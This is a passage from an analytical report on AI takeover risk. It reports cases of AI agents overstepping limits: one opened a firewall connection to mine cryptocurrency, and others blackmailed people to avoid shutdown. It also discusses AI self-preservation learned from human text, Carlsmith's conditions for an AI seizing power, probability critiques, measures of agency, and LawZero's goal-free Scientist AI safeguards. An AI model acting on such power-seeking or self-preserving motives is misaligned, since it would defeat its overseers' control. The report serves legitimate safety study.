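It is also unclear whether a developer can remove an AI's planning without losing its capability. Soares argues that an AI that can design a machine for a particular real-world job must be focusing its thinking on consequences, which he would call planning. Carlsmith's counterexample is the squirrel, which evolved to store nuts for the winter but doesn't work out other ways of surviving it. An AI might similarly do something complicated in a way too rigid to extend to seizing power. Soares agrees that such a system would be the best known way to save the world if anyone could build it, but he doesn't expect that anyone can.

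### The multiple-stage objection

Some critics distrust any estimate that multiplies a long list of probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 per cent chance, or about 2 per cent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

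Yudkowsky blames three errors for making such estimates too low. People don't revise their views enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage pulls the total down. This third error has a large effect with six premises. If each has a probability of 95 per cent, the product is 74 per cent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80 per cent gets 26 per cent.

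In a 2025 comment on *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of this fallacy and mocked him for giving only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. This misdescribed the second premise, which is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower class than agentic AI. Yudkowsky later accepted a correction, but his accusation of the fallacy doesn't depend on that mistake.

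One reply is that splitting a question into stages isn't itself an error. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. In a reply reposted with *the multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman said that his figures were already conditional and that he had left out alternative paths because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error, in which someone who lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each can make almost anything look likely. Ten routes at 5 per cent each add up to 50 per cent, even if the true figure for each is 1 per cent.

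Carlsmith anticipated the objection and tried a shorter chain of three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. This is a weak test, as he admits, because he already had the longer version in mind and tried to keep his figures consistent.

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises doesn't have to produce a low number. Soares shares Yudkowsky's worry about multiple stages, but he gave a probability of 85 per cent that APS systems will be feasible, 95 per cent that alignment will be much harder, and 95 per cent that the resulting failures will be catastrophic. The total is 77 per cent, about seventeen times Carlsmith's figure. Soares's probabilities for the three premises are respectively 1.3, 2.7 and almost five times Carlsmith's, so most of the gap comes from a disagreement about alignment and its consequences, though a reluctance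 to give extreme probabilities may explain part of it.

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reports median estimates for the six premises from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction: 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent. These multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but the superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 per cent, about five times as high.

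Yudkowsky would predict a gap in that direction, but taking medians can produce it without any error in reasoning. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives them 90 and 20 per cent, the second 20 and 90, and the third 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20 per cent, and the two medians multiply to 4 per cent. But multiplying each forecaster's own two probabilities gives 18, 18 and 4 per cent, with a median of 18.

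The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The sixth, which he regards as largely a question of ethics, does not affect the probability of takeover. Without it, his probabilities multiply to 5.4 per cent and theirs to about 0.5 per cent. They disagree most about whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of human control, which he considers 40 per cent likely and they consider 5 per cent likely.

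### The prerequisites of 2025

Premises 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith's conclusion requires that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, despite whatever else they value, and Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence haven't shown this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

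Some of Thorstad's evidence that they wouldn't is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a system hiding its goals would refuse too, and Thorstad acknowledges that misaligned systems may have reasons to deceive us. His point about the gap in the argument doesn't depend on GPT-4o's answer.

Carlsmith had already conceded something similar in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power. He writes there that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in earlier work, including the 2021 report. He replaces it with a list of prerequisites for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful and unintended ways.

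| Type | Prerequisite | How he treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The AI can make plans and choose between them | Present or absent |
| Agency | Planning actually drives its behaviour in this case | Present or absent |
| Agency | It is coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose | Threshold ("adequate") |
| Agency | It considers a plan that involves going rogue | Present or absent |
| Motivation | It cares at least a little about outcomes in the world | Present or absent |
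| Motivation | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead | Threshold ("adequate") |
| Incentive | Going rogue looks better to it than its best alternative | Several quantities, weighed together |

The time horizon an AI needs for power-seeking to be useful to it depends on how quickly it can gain and use power. In Carlsmith's example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. An AI that hacks faster might have time, so a time limit that makes today's model safe may be too long for its successor. The threshold for one property therefore falls as another rises, whereas the simple multiplicative rule assumes that thresholds are fixed.

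The incentive prerequisite works differently because its parts can offset one another. Carlsmith names four: how satisfied the AI is with its best non-rogue option, how much it wants the power it could gain (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way (inhibition), and how much it dislikes failing. The likelihood of success matters too. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier version of the essay, he assumes that the AI makes something like an expected-value calculation. One simple way to write it is that the AI goes rogue if

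*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *A* is ambition, *I* is inhibition, *F* is aversion to failure and *S* is satisfaction with the alternative.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50 per cent chance of success and a life on the run if she succeeds. With values invented for illustration (*A* = 10, *I* = 2, *F* = 6 and *S* = 3), the left side comes to 1, which is less than *S*, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 95 per cent, the left side becomes 7.3 and she steals the money. The company could still prevent the theft by raising *I* to 7, perhaps by hiring someone with stronger scruples. None of these quantities has to be zero for the employee to stay honest.

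An AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover gets much simpler if it could succeed very easily and in many different ways. It would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a path that avoided its inhibitions, so it would need only a slight preference for having taken over. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that takeover would be this easy. He imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family. Ruling the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but that isn't worth a month away from home. They would find takeover attractive only if they had to give up almost nothing for it. He thinks an AI could plausibly get powerful enough to take over that easily, especially if progress is very fast, but other strong AI systems might by then be helping people guard against it.

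Developers could intervene on each prerequisite. They could limit an AI's planning, coherence, knowledge of its own situation or time horizon. They could also shape its motives, or use better security to make going rogue less likely to succeed. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

Some of these interventions are already late, because Carlsmith thinks existing agents can plan, act on their plans, follow them through and care about outcomes, at least in weak forms. He is less sure whether they consider going rogue and how far ahead they look. He sees no strong commercial case for an AI with an unlimited time horizon, and many useful tasks are short, so developers may lose relatively little by limiting the horizon. But the limit may be hard to enforce, because training can give a system long-term concerns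 that nobody intended. An AI that learns to avoid causing harm, for example, might also start trying to minimize harm in the distant future.

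## Measuring the properties by degree: a grid world and four profiled systems

The multiplicative and minimum rules require scores for how capable, general and agentic a particular system is, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't provide. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) define such scores for a simple program that moves around a grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead place real products, including a self-driving car, on scales of ranked levels.

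### Scoring an agent on a grid

An agent starts in one cell of a rectangular grid, a goal occupies another, and some cells may be pits. At each step the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal ends the episode, but an agent that falls into a pit stays there until time runs out. Burden and Hernández-Orallo define the agent's risk as the probability that it falls into a pit, averaged over many arrangements of the grid.

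They measure a grid's difficulty by how often an agent that moves at random fails to reach the goal in time. If it succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts, the difficulty is 0.1. They then plot another agent's success rate against difficulty. The resulting line, called the agent characteristic curve, comes from item response theory, a statistical method for separating a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

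Capability is the area under this curve. An average score would be less useful because it depends on the mix of tasks, and adding enough impossible ones would push it towards zero. Those tasks don't change the area, since they only extend the curve along the bottom of the graph.

Generality is how steeply the curve falls. Suppose two agents both have a capability of 0.5. One solves every grid up to a difficulty of 0.5 and none beyond it. The other finds the goal only when it is in the upper half of the grid, so it solves half the grids at every difficulty. The first agent's curve drops sharply at 0.5, while the second's is flat. The first counts as more general because it solves all the easy grids.

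This is narrower than generality in the usual sense. A Go program that beats every weak opponent and loses to every strong one would have a steep curve, even though it can only play Go. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture how much the tasks differ. An assessor would have to start with a varied enough set of tasks.

Their third property is control, by which they mean how reliable and deliberate an agent's actions are. They measure it with entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An agent that might turn up almost anywhere on the grid has high entropy, and one that takes the same short route every time has low entropy. Control is the gap between the highest possible entropy and the agent's own:

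*C* = average of (*H*max − *H*), over the grids where the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

Here *H* is the entropy of the cells the agent is expected to visit, and *δ* is a failure rate that the assessor chooses. A random walker has very low control. An agent that always takes the best route to the goal has high control, capability and generality.

### Whether more control lowers risk

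Control is the closest of the three properties to agency, but Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more of it makes an agent less dangerous. If an agent's control increases, its entropy must fall on the grids where it usually succeeds. It therefore strays less often from the paths that lead to the goal and has fewer chances to fall into a pit.

The argument covers only grids where the agent succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. An agent in a pit can't reach the goal, so it falls into a pit on those grids at most 5 per cent of the time, and more control can only reduce that 5 per cent. Most falls may happen on grids where the agent usually fails, which the definition of control leaves out. An agent's control could even rise along with its risk if it got worse and started to fail on grids where it used to wander, because those grids would drop out of the average.

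Burden and Hernández-Orallo also add the condition that the system's goals fit people's safety standards, since reliability doesn't make a system safe if its goal is harmful. This matters a great deal for takeover, because the same increase in control could make one system safer and another more dangerous. The simple product *c* × *g* × *a* can't represent that, since increasing one factor never lowers the score.

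They sometimes also use "control" to mean how much power a system has over its surroundings. More control in this sense gives the system new affordances, and they expect it to increase risk. The entropy measure doesn't capture this kind of control, since a robot that follows the same route every day has low entropy whether it carries post or explosives.

Greater capability can also either lower or raise risk. Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that very incompetent systems are dangerous because they don't do their jobs, as when a self-driving car can't recognize pedestrians. But people can anticipate many of these failures. As a system improves, people find it harder to foresee how it will carry out a task, especially once it is better at the task than they are. The risk of harm could therefore fall as a system becomes competent and rise again as it surpasses its supervisors. Takeover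 risk might still rise steadily with capability, though, because an incompetent system is very unlikely to seize power.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo define the measures and make a theoretical argument about how they relate to risk, but they report no experiment in which they measured how often agents fell into pits.

### Side effects in SafeLife

A year later, two of the same researchers and a colleague measured how much accidental damage agents did as they got better at a task (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, 2021). They used SafeLife, a test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) for studying side effects.

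SafeLife takes its rules from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. An agent that places a single living cell next to a stable pattern can therefore destroy the pattern some steps later.

In the experiment, an agent had up to 1,000 steps to create living cells in marked positions and then leave through an exit. The board also contained green patterns unrelated to the task, and sparing or damaging them did not affect the agent's reward. After each episode, the researchers simulated another 1,000 steps and compared the green cells with those on a board where the agent had never existed. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed none of the green cells, and a score of 1 usually means it destroyed them all. The score can exceed 1 if the agent causes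 extra green cells to appear.

Burden and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms for learning by trial and error, Deep Q-Networks (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and compared these agents with one that acted at random. Each agent played 13,000 episodes, 1,000 at each of 13 difficulty settings.

| Agent | Training steps | Tasks passed | Exploration rate | Side-effect score |
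|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.069 | 0.229 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.110 | 0.268 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.121 | 0.247 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.130 | 0.241 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.148 | 0.243 |
| Random | None | 9.7% | 0.347 | 0.688 |

The agent that passed the fewest tasks did the least damage, probably because it moved around so little. But the random agent also passed few tasks and did by far the most damage. The best agent passed 16 times as many tasks as the worst, with almost the same side-effect score. A safety assessor could have inferred very little about how much harm an agent did from how capable it was.

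Exploration was a better guide to side effects. The agent that explored least had the lowest side-effect score, and the two that explored most had the highest. This loosely fits the earlier argument about control, because an agent that explores less has fewer opportunities to break things. But exploration isn't the same as entropy, and part of the pattern may come from the boards, since crowded ones are harder to explore.

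Burden and colleagues also grouped episodes by how much reward the agent earned. For the PPO agents, side effects increased as reward rose from 0 to 0.4 of the maximum and then fell slowly. The researchers suggest that agents do most damage when they only partly know what to do. That is plausible, but a middling reward can also mean the board was difficult. The experiment doesn't show that every agent goes through a dangerous middle stage as it learns. The DQN averages do peak at 10 million training steps, but only slightly, and the PPO averages are highest at 5 million.

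*How Sure to Be Safe?* (Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh, 2022) reports a later experiment in which task difficulty affected the size of the side effects. The researchers also gave agents a measure of their own confidence and made them switch to a safer policy when it fell too low. This improved the best available trade-offs between performance and safety. In terms of the rules, it reduced harm without requiring a general reduction in capability.

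### Four profiles

The measures above need thousands of trials in a world simple enough to simulate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted something that regulators could use on commercial products, so they described levels ranked from 0 to 5. The table summarizes three of their four scales.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
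| 1 | Does one task automatically, with direct oversight of the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
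| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Works across most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | Does everything that human cognition can do |

The remaining scale, efficacy, combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. The environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning the system affects the world through people.

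| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This table has its own rule for combining impact and environment. A system that only observes scores zero in every environment, as it would if the two ratings were multiplied. For all other systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in effect add the ratings, because one step up in either impact or environment always adds one level. A constrained system in the physical world therefore ties with an intermediate one that works through people. Numbering the other impacts and the environments from 1 to 3 and multiplying them would instead give the first system 3 and the second 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the table initial guidance and say that its weights may need adjusting.

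They use the scales to profile four systems. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start and end its games, and it can't affect anything outside the Go board. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, can use tools such as a web browser to carry out longer series of actions. A Waymo self-driving car acts directly on the physical world but can only drive.

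| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles describe only those versions in those settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that tools, memory or a new deployment can change the same model's profile. Today's leading agents are much more capable than any of the four systems.

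The profiles have no separate scale for capability, one of the properties in the original rules, so AlphaGo's profile would look much the same if it were a mediocre player rather than a superhuman one. They instead split agency into roughly three parts: autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Other researchers have still found this split useful, and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses it to describe agents built on language models.

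### The four systems under each rule

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't combine a system's four levels into an overall score. The calculation below is this report's own illustration of doing so. It uses two versions of the counting rule, one with a cutoff at level 3 and one with a cutoff at level 4.

| System | Count at level 3 or above | Count at level 4 or above | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
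| AlphaGo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 4 | 1 | 3 | 108 |
| Waymo car | 3 | 3 | 2 | 128 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores highest under the minimum rule because none of its levels is very low. The Waymo car's low generality gives it the same minimum score as ChatGPT-3.5, which can't act without a person. But the car has the highest product, because its three 4s outweigh its low generality. The counting rule ranks Claude first with a cutoff of level 3 and the car first with a cutoff of level 4. A threshold rule would classify only Claude as dangerous at the lower cutoff and none of the four systems at the higher one.

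Ranking the car first seems wrong for takeover risk, since it can only drive. It comes first partly because agency enters the product as three factors and generality as one. Splitting a property into more factors gives it more weight in a product, even if nobody intended that. If an assessor instead averages autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity into one agency score and multiplies that by generality, Claude scores 10, the car 8, ChatGPT-3.5 7 and AlphaGo 2.

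The rules also respond differently to upgrades. If a developer gave ChatGPT-3.5 tools that raised its efficacy from 2 to 3 and changed nothing else, its product would rise by half, from 36 to 54, and its count at the lower cutoff would rise from two to three. Its minimum would stay at 2 because its autonomy would still be 2.

### Why ranked levels can't be multiplied

Ranked levels show only which system has more of a property, so any numbers can label them as long as the order stays the same. But changing the labels can change which system has the larger product. Suppose one system has levels 1 and 4 on two properties and another has levels 2 and 3. Their products are 4 and 6, so the second system looks riskier. If the top label changes from 4 to 10, the products become 10 and 6, and the first looks riskier, even though neither system has changed.

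The ranking of the four profiles can change in the same way. If level 4 were worth 3.5 on every scale and the other levels kept their numbers, Claude's product would be about 95 and the Waymo car's about 86. Claude would come first whenever level 4 was worth less than about 3.67. The description of level 4 gives no basis for choosing between 3.5, 4 and 10.

The minimum rule does better, because in the two-property example the second system still has the higher minimum, 2 against 1, after the top label changes to 10. But the order is safe only if all the scales change together. If an assessor relabels levels 1 and 2 of the first property as 5 and 6 and leaves the second property alone, the first system has levels 5 and 4 and the second has 6 and 3. Their minimums are now 4 and 3, so the order flips. The minimum rule therefore assumes that level 3 on one scale matches level 3 on another. Kasirzadeh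 and Gabriel give no reason to think that a system able to run most tasks alone is as autonomous as a system working across several domains is general.

Some comparisons need no such assumption. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches or exceeds ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale, so it can't score lower on risk under any rule in which more of a property never reduces risk. Claude and the Waymo car also both match or exceed AlphaGo on every scale. That settles three of the six possible pairs. Whether Claude is riskier than the car can't be determined from the levels alone, because Claude has more generality and the car has more autonomy and efficacy.

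### Measures with a true zero

Multiplying the levels of two properties requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios, as length does. Temperature in Celsius doesn't qualify, even though its steps are equal, because its zero is only the freezing point of water. Suppose two systems have levels (1, 4) and (2, 3), so their products are 4 and 6. If the zero of the first property moves so that every system gains 10 points, the levels become (11, 4) and (12, 3), and the products become 44 and 36, which reverses the order.

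The capability measure in the grid world has a true zero, for an agent that never reaches the goal. Its ratios are less secure because they depend on how difficulty is defined. An agent that solves every grid up to a difficulty of 0.9 and none beyond has 1.8 times the capability of one that stops at 0.5. But difficulty could equally be defined as the negative logarithm of the random walker's success rate, a measure that is also zero for the easiest grids. The first agent would then have 3.3 times the capability of the second.

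Burden and Hernández-Orallo later worked with a larger team that set out to build ratio scales for AI. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) grade how much each of 16,108 test questions demands of a system on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Level 0 means no demand, and level 6 is meant to be twice as demanding as level 3. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people can answer a question at each extra level, so about one person in 100 can answer at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6. If the comparison group were instead specialists who were 100 times as likely to answer correctly, both questions would drop two levels, to 1 and 4, and the harder one would demand four times as much rather than twice. Because the ratios depend on the choice of comparison group, the scales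 don't quite achieve the aim of being ratio scales. They also measure capability rather than agency.

The choice between rules also arises in measuring generality. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) starts from published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains. Their ordinary average is 58 per cent, while their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 16 per cent. Weak domains lower the harmonic mean even more, and it rounds to zero. The minimum is also zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

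The geometric mean should also be zero, but Fourati replaces any zero with a tiny positive number so that the whole score isn't zero. The result then depends on the number chosen. If it were a thousand times larger, GPT-5's score would roughly double, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. Using a floor is defensible, since scoring zero on a memory test means failing that test's questions and doesn't prove a complete absence of memory. But for the same reason, the test has no true zero. Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of stricter and more lenient means, and gives GPT-5 24 per cent.

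Measures of agency vary even more. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the available tests and finds that there is no standard definition of an agent and that evaluation is limited or inconsistent in several areas. One index it describes gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one. An agent that uses tools constantly, half the time well and half the time badly, would score zero, the same as if it had no skill with tools.

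*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks autonomy in five levels according to the user's role, and treats it as a design choice that developers can change without altering a system's capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) ties autonomy to task complexity, measured by the number of steps in an agent's workflow. A step count has a true zero and meaningful ratios, but steps may differ greatly in difficulty, so ten routine clicks may need less autonomy than one decision about whom to hire.

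Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment as a more promising measure of efficacy. It estimates how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, and it approaches zero for a system that can only watch. They haven't applied it to their four systems, and they say choosing and validating measures remains a major task.

The best candidate measure of goal-directedness comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always does, it scores 0.69, which is 3.6 times as much in any unit. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and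 so does any system that can't affect the outcome in question.

This measures evidence of a goal rather than the strength of the goal, even though it looks like a ratio scale. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can score low because the observer didn't test for the goal it has. Measuring a language model's goals in terms of the text it writes would reveal little, because any fixed pattern of output looks like perfect pursuit of that output. The measure also takes a lot of computation, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on a grid of 40 cells. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues also used a grid, but with a language model as the agent. They examined its internal representations as well as its moves, and concluded that behaviour alone isn't enough to establish how an agent pursues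 its goals.

So no current measure gives a language model agent a degree of agency or generality that one can safely multiply. Even a ratio scale wouldn't be enough, since someone would still have to show that doubling the measure doubles the risk. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale, for example, but the chance that paper catches fire isn't proportional to its temperature in kelvins.

To use ranked levels in a product, an assessor can first estimate the probability that each level is high enough for takeover, as in the earlier derivation from unknown thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that this probability is 2 per cent for level 2, 20 per cent for level 3 and 50 per cent for level 4 on all four scales, and that the thresholds are independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gets 0.4 per cent and the Waymo car 0.25 per cent. If the probability for level 2 is 5 per cent instead, the car gets about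 0.6 per cent, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These products have a clear meaning, but the ranking depends on how likely it is that a system with very little generality could take over, and the profiles contain no evidence about that.

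## Scientist AI: keeping intelligence and removing goals

If nobody can measure agency well enough to reduce it by a known amount, a developer might try to build an AI with no goals at all. Yoshua Bengio and twelve coauthors proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in their February 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, and its only actions would be its answers. They want to use it to speed up research, check AI agents' proposed actions before the agents take them, and help people build smarter systems safely.

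LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI. In July 2026, it released a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to give the system hidden goals. But people could still give it goals themselves.

### The three pillars

The 2025 paper describes three "pillars" of agency: affordances, goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to learn and reason). Intelligence here is close to capability, so capability is part of agency instead of a separate property. Generality isn't a pillar, and the paper treats a narrow system as one with limited intelligence.

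A chess program is goal-directed on this account because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns how often each label applies to a picture is not goal-directed unless its engineers artificially give one label double weight. A language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals either, though further training usually gives it some. Dung sets a lower standard by counting accurate text prediction as a minimal goal, whereas the 2025 paper is concerned with preferences about the world.

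According to the paper, each pillar is "a matter of degree", but a system needs all three to pose the dangers described, so eliminating any one would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". Something that comes in degrees can still be necessary, as oxygen is for fire. But if those dangers require all three pillars, eliminating one should prevent every such danger, which is a stronger conclusion than the paper draws.

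The paper doesn't list the exceptions, but it discusses several problems that could explain the word "most". A predictor without goals can still change what it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the choice between them affects the world even if the system has no preference. Narrow agents might also collude. Finally, a pillar that engineers have removed can return by accident during training, or a user can restore it.

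The Scientist AI proposal therefore restricts two pillars, affordances and goal-directedness, and one stated reason for restricting both is that agency comes in degrees. Whether the second restriction helps depends on how the pillars combine. If two pillars are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, as in the earlier example, cutting a second to 0.1 lowers the product from 0.081 to 0.009 but leaves the minimum at 0.1. Under a threshold rule, the second cut helps only if the first one fails. The proposal doesn't specify a rule, but restricting both pillars makes most sense if its designers expect some agency to remain.

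Bengio and his co-authors credit the framework to the AI researcher David Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark, and cite Krueger for the claim about eliminating one property. The sources they cite are a workshop talk and a newspaper column, so the claim depends mainly on the paper's own reasoning. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, counts autonomy but not goals in its tiers. A system that has its own goal but waits for approval at every step would have little autonomy but could still have all three of Bengio's pillars.

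### Where unintended goals come from

An AI designed without goals can still acquire them in training. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this "implicit agency" and traces it to the two main stages of training a language model. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate human text, much of it written by people pursuing their own goals. Most people don't want to die, for example, so a model that imitates them may resist shutdown. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for results, such as correct solutions or answers that users like, which favours models that pursue goals more coherently.

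LawZero's examples include a 2025 report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba that one of their AI agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used its chips to mine cryptocurrency. In another example, an Anthropic experiment, models with control of a fictional company's email resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown. LawZero acknowledges that the laboratory scenarios were partly contrived, and that Claude stopped blackmailing when its instructions put ethical principles first. The Alibaba case is harder to dismiss because nobody staged it. But all these systems were already agents, so the examples show that agents can acquire goals nobody gave them and are weaker evidence about a system that only predicts.

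### How LawZero tries to keep goals out

To prevent the system from learning goals by imitation, LawZero would rewrite the training data, a step it calls contextualization. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would enter the data as facts. Nearly everything else would enter as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although the claim is false. The system would have to use all the evidence to estimate whether such claims are true. If people filled the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about those people without having to believe them.

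A Scientist AI would treat a sentence such as "I won't let them switch me off" as evidence about its author, rather than learning to continue it. LawZero plans to start from a randomly initialized network because existing language models have already learned to imitate people, even though starting from one of those models would give it a very large head start.

To prevent the system from learning goals through rewards, LawZero requires "consequence invariance", which means training must not depend on the effects of the system's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who is asked to forecast the result. He could make his forecast come true by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Developers would therefore score Scientist AI only against a fixed set of past data. They couldn't reward it for the effects of its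 advice, or even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts were after release.

The system could still learn to predict the effects of its own answers. During training, it would face hypothetical questions, such as how likely an event would be if it gave a certain answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate responses to these questions is an open problem.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a simple example of what invariance rules out. A counter sits on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. If the predictor announces a higher probability of a step to the right, that step becomes more likely, so the predictor could steer the counter. Let *b*(*z*) be how far the announced probability of a step to the right is above one half when the counter is at position *z*. Left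 and right are interchangeable in this world, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

A predictor steering the counter towards +5 would push right at both −2 and +2, which violates invariance. But a predictor that pushes the counter towards 0 from both sides satisfies it, so invariance doesn't exclude all steering. Invariance also gives less protection where the world has fewer symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how much less. They require the training process to be invariant, but not every partly trained predictor, because imperfect predictors will almost always make lopsided errors.

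Scientist AI also has to come up with ideas, so LawZero divides the work between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which judges how likely they are to be true. Only the estimator has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a forecast of how a new policy will affect a country doesn't come with a proof that anyone can check.

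### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even with these precautions, training might accidentally produce a predictor with a hidden goal. The 2025 paper argued that this was unlikely because the system favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a hidden agenda into a theory halves the theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. This argument covers the theories the system considers, but a hidden goal could also be in the weights of the neural network that evaluates them. The 2026 safety case is meant to cover that possibility too.

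The designers choose a harmful event *H*, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of *H* compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will make a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it will and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, telling the user would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

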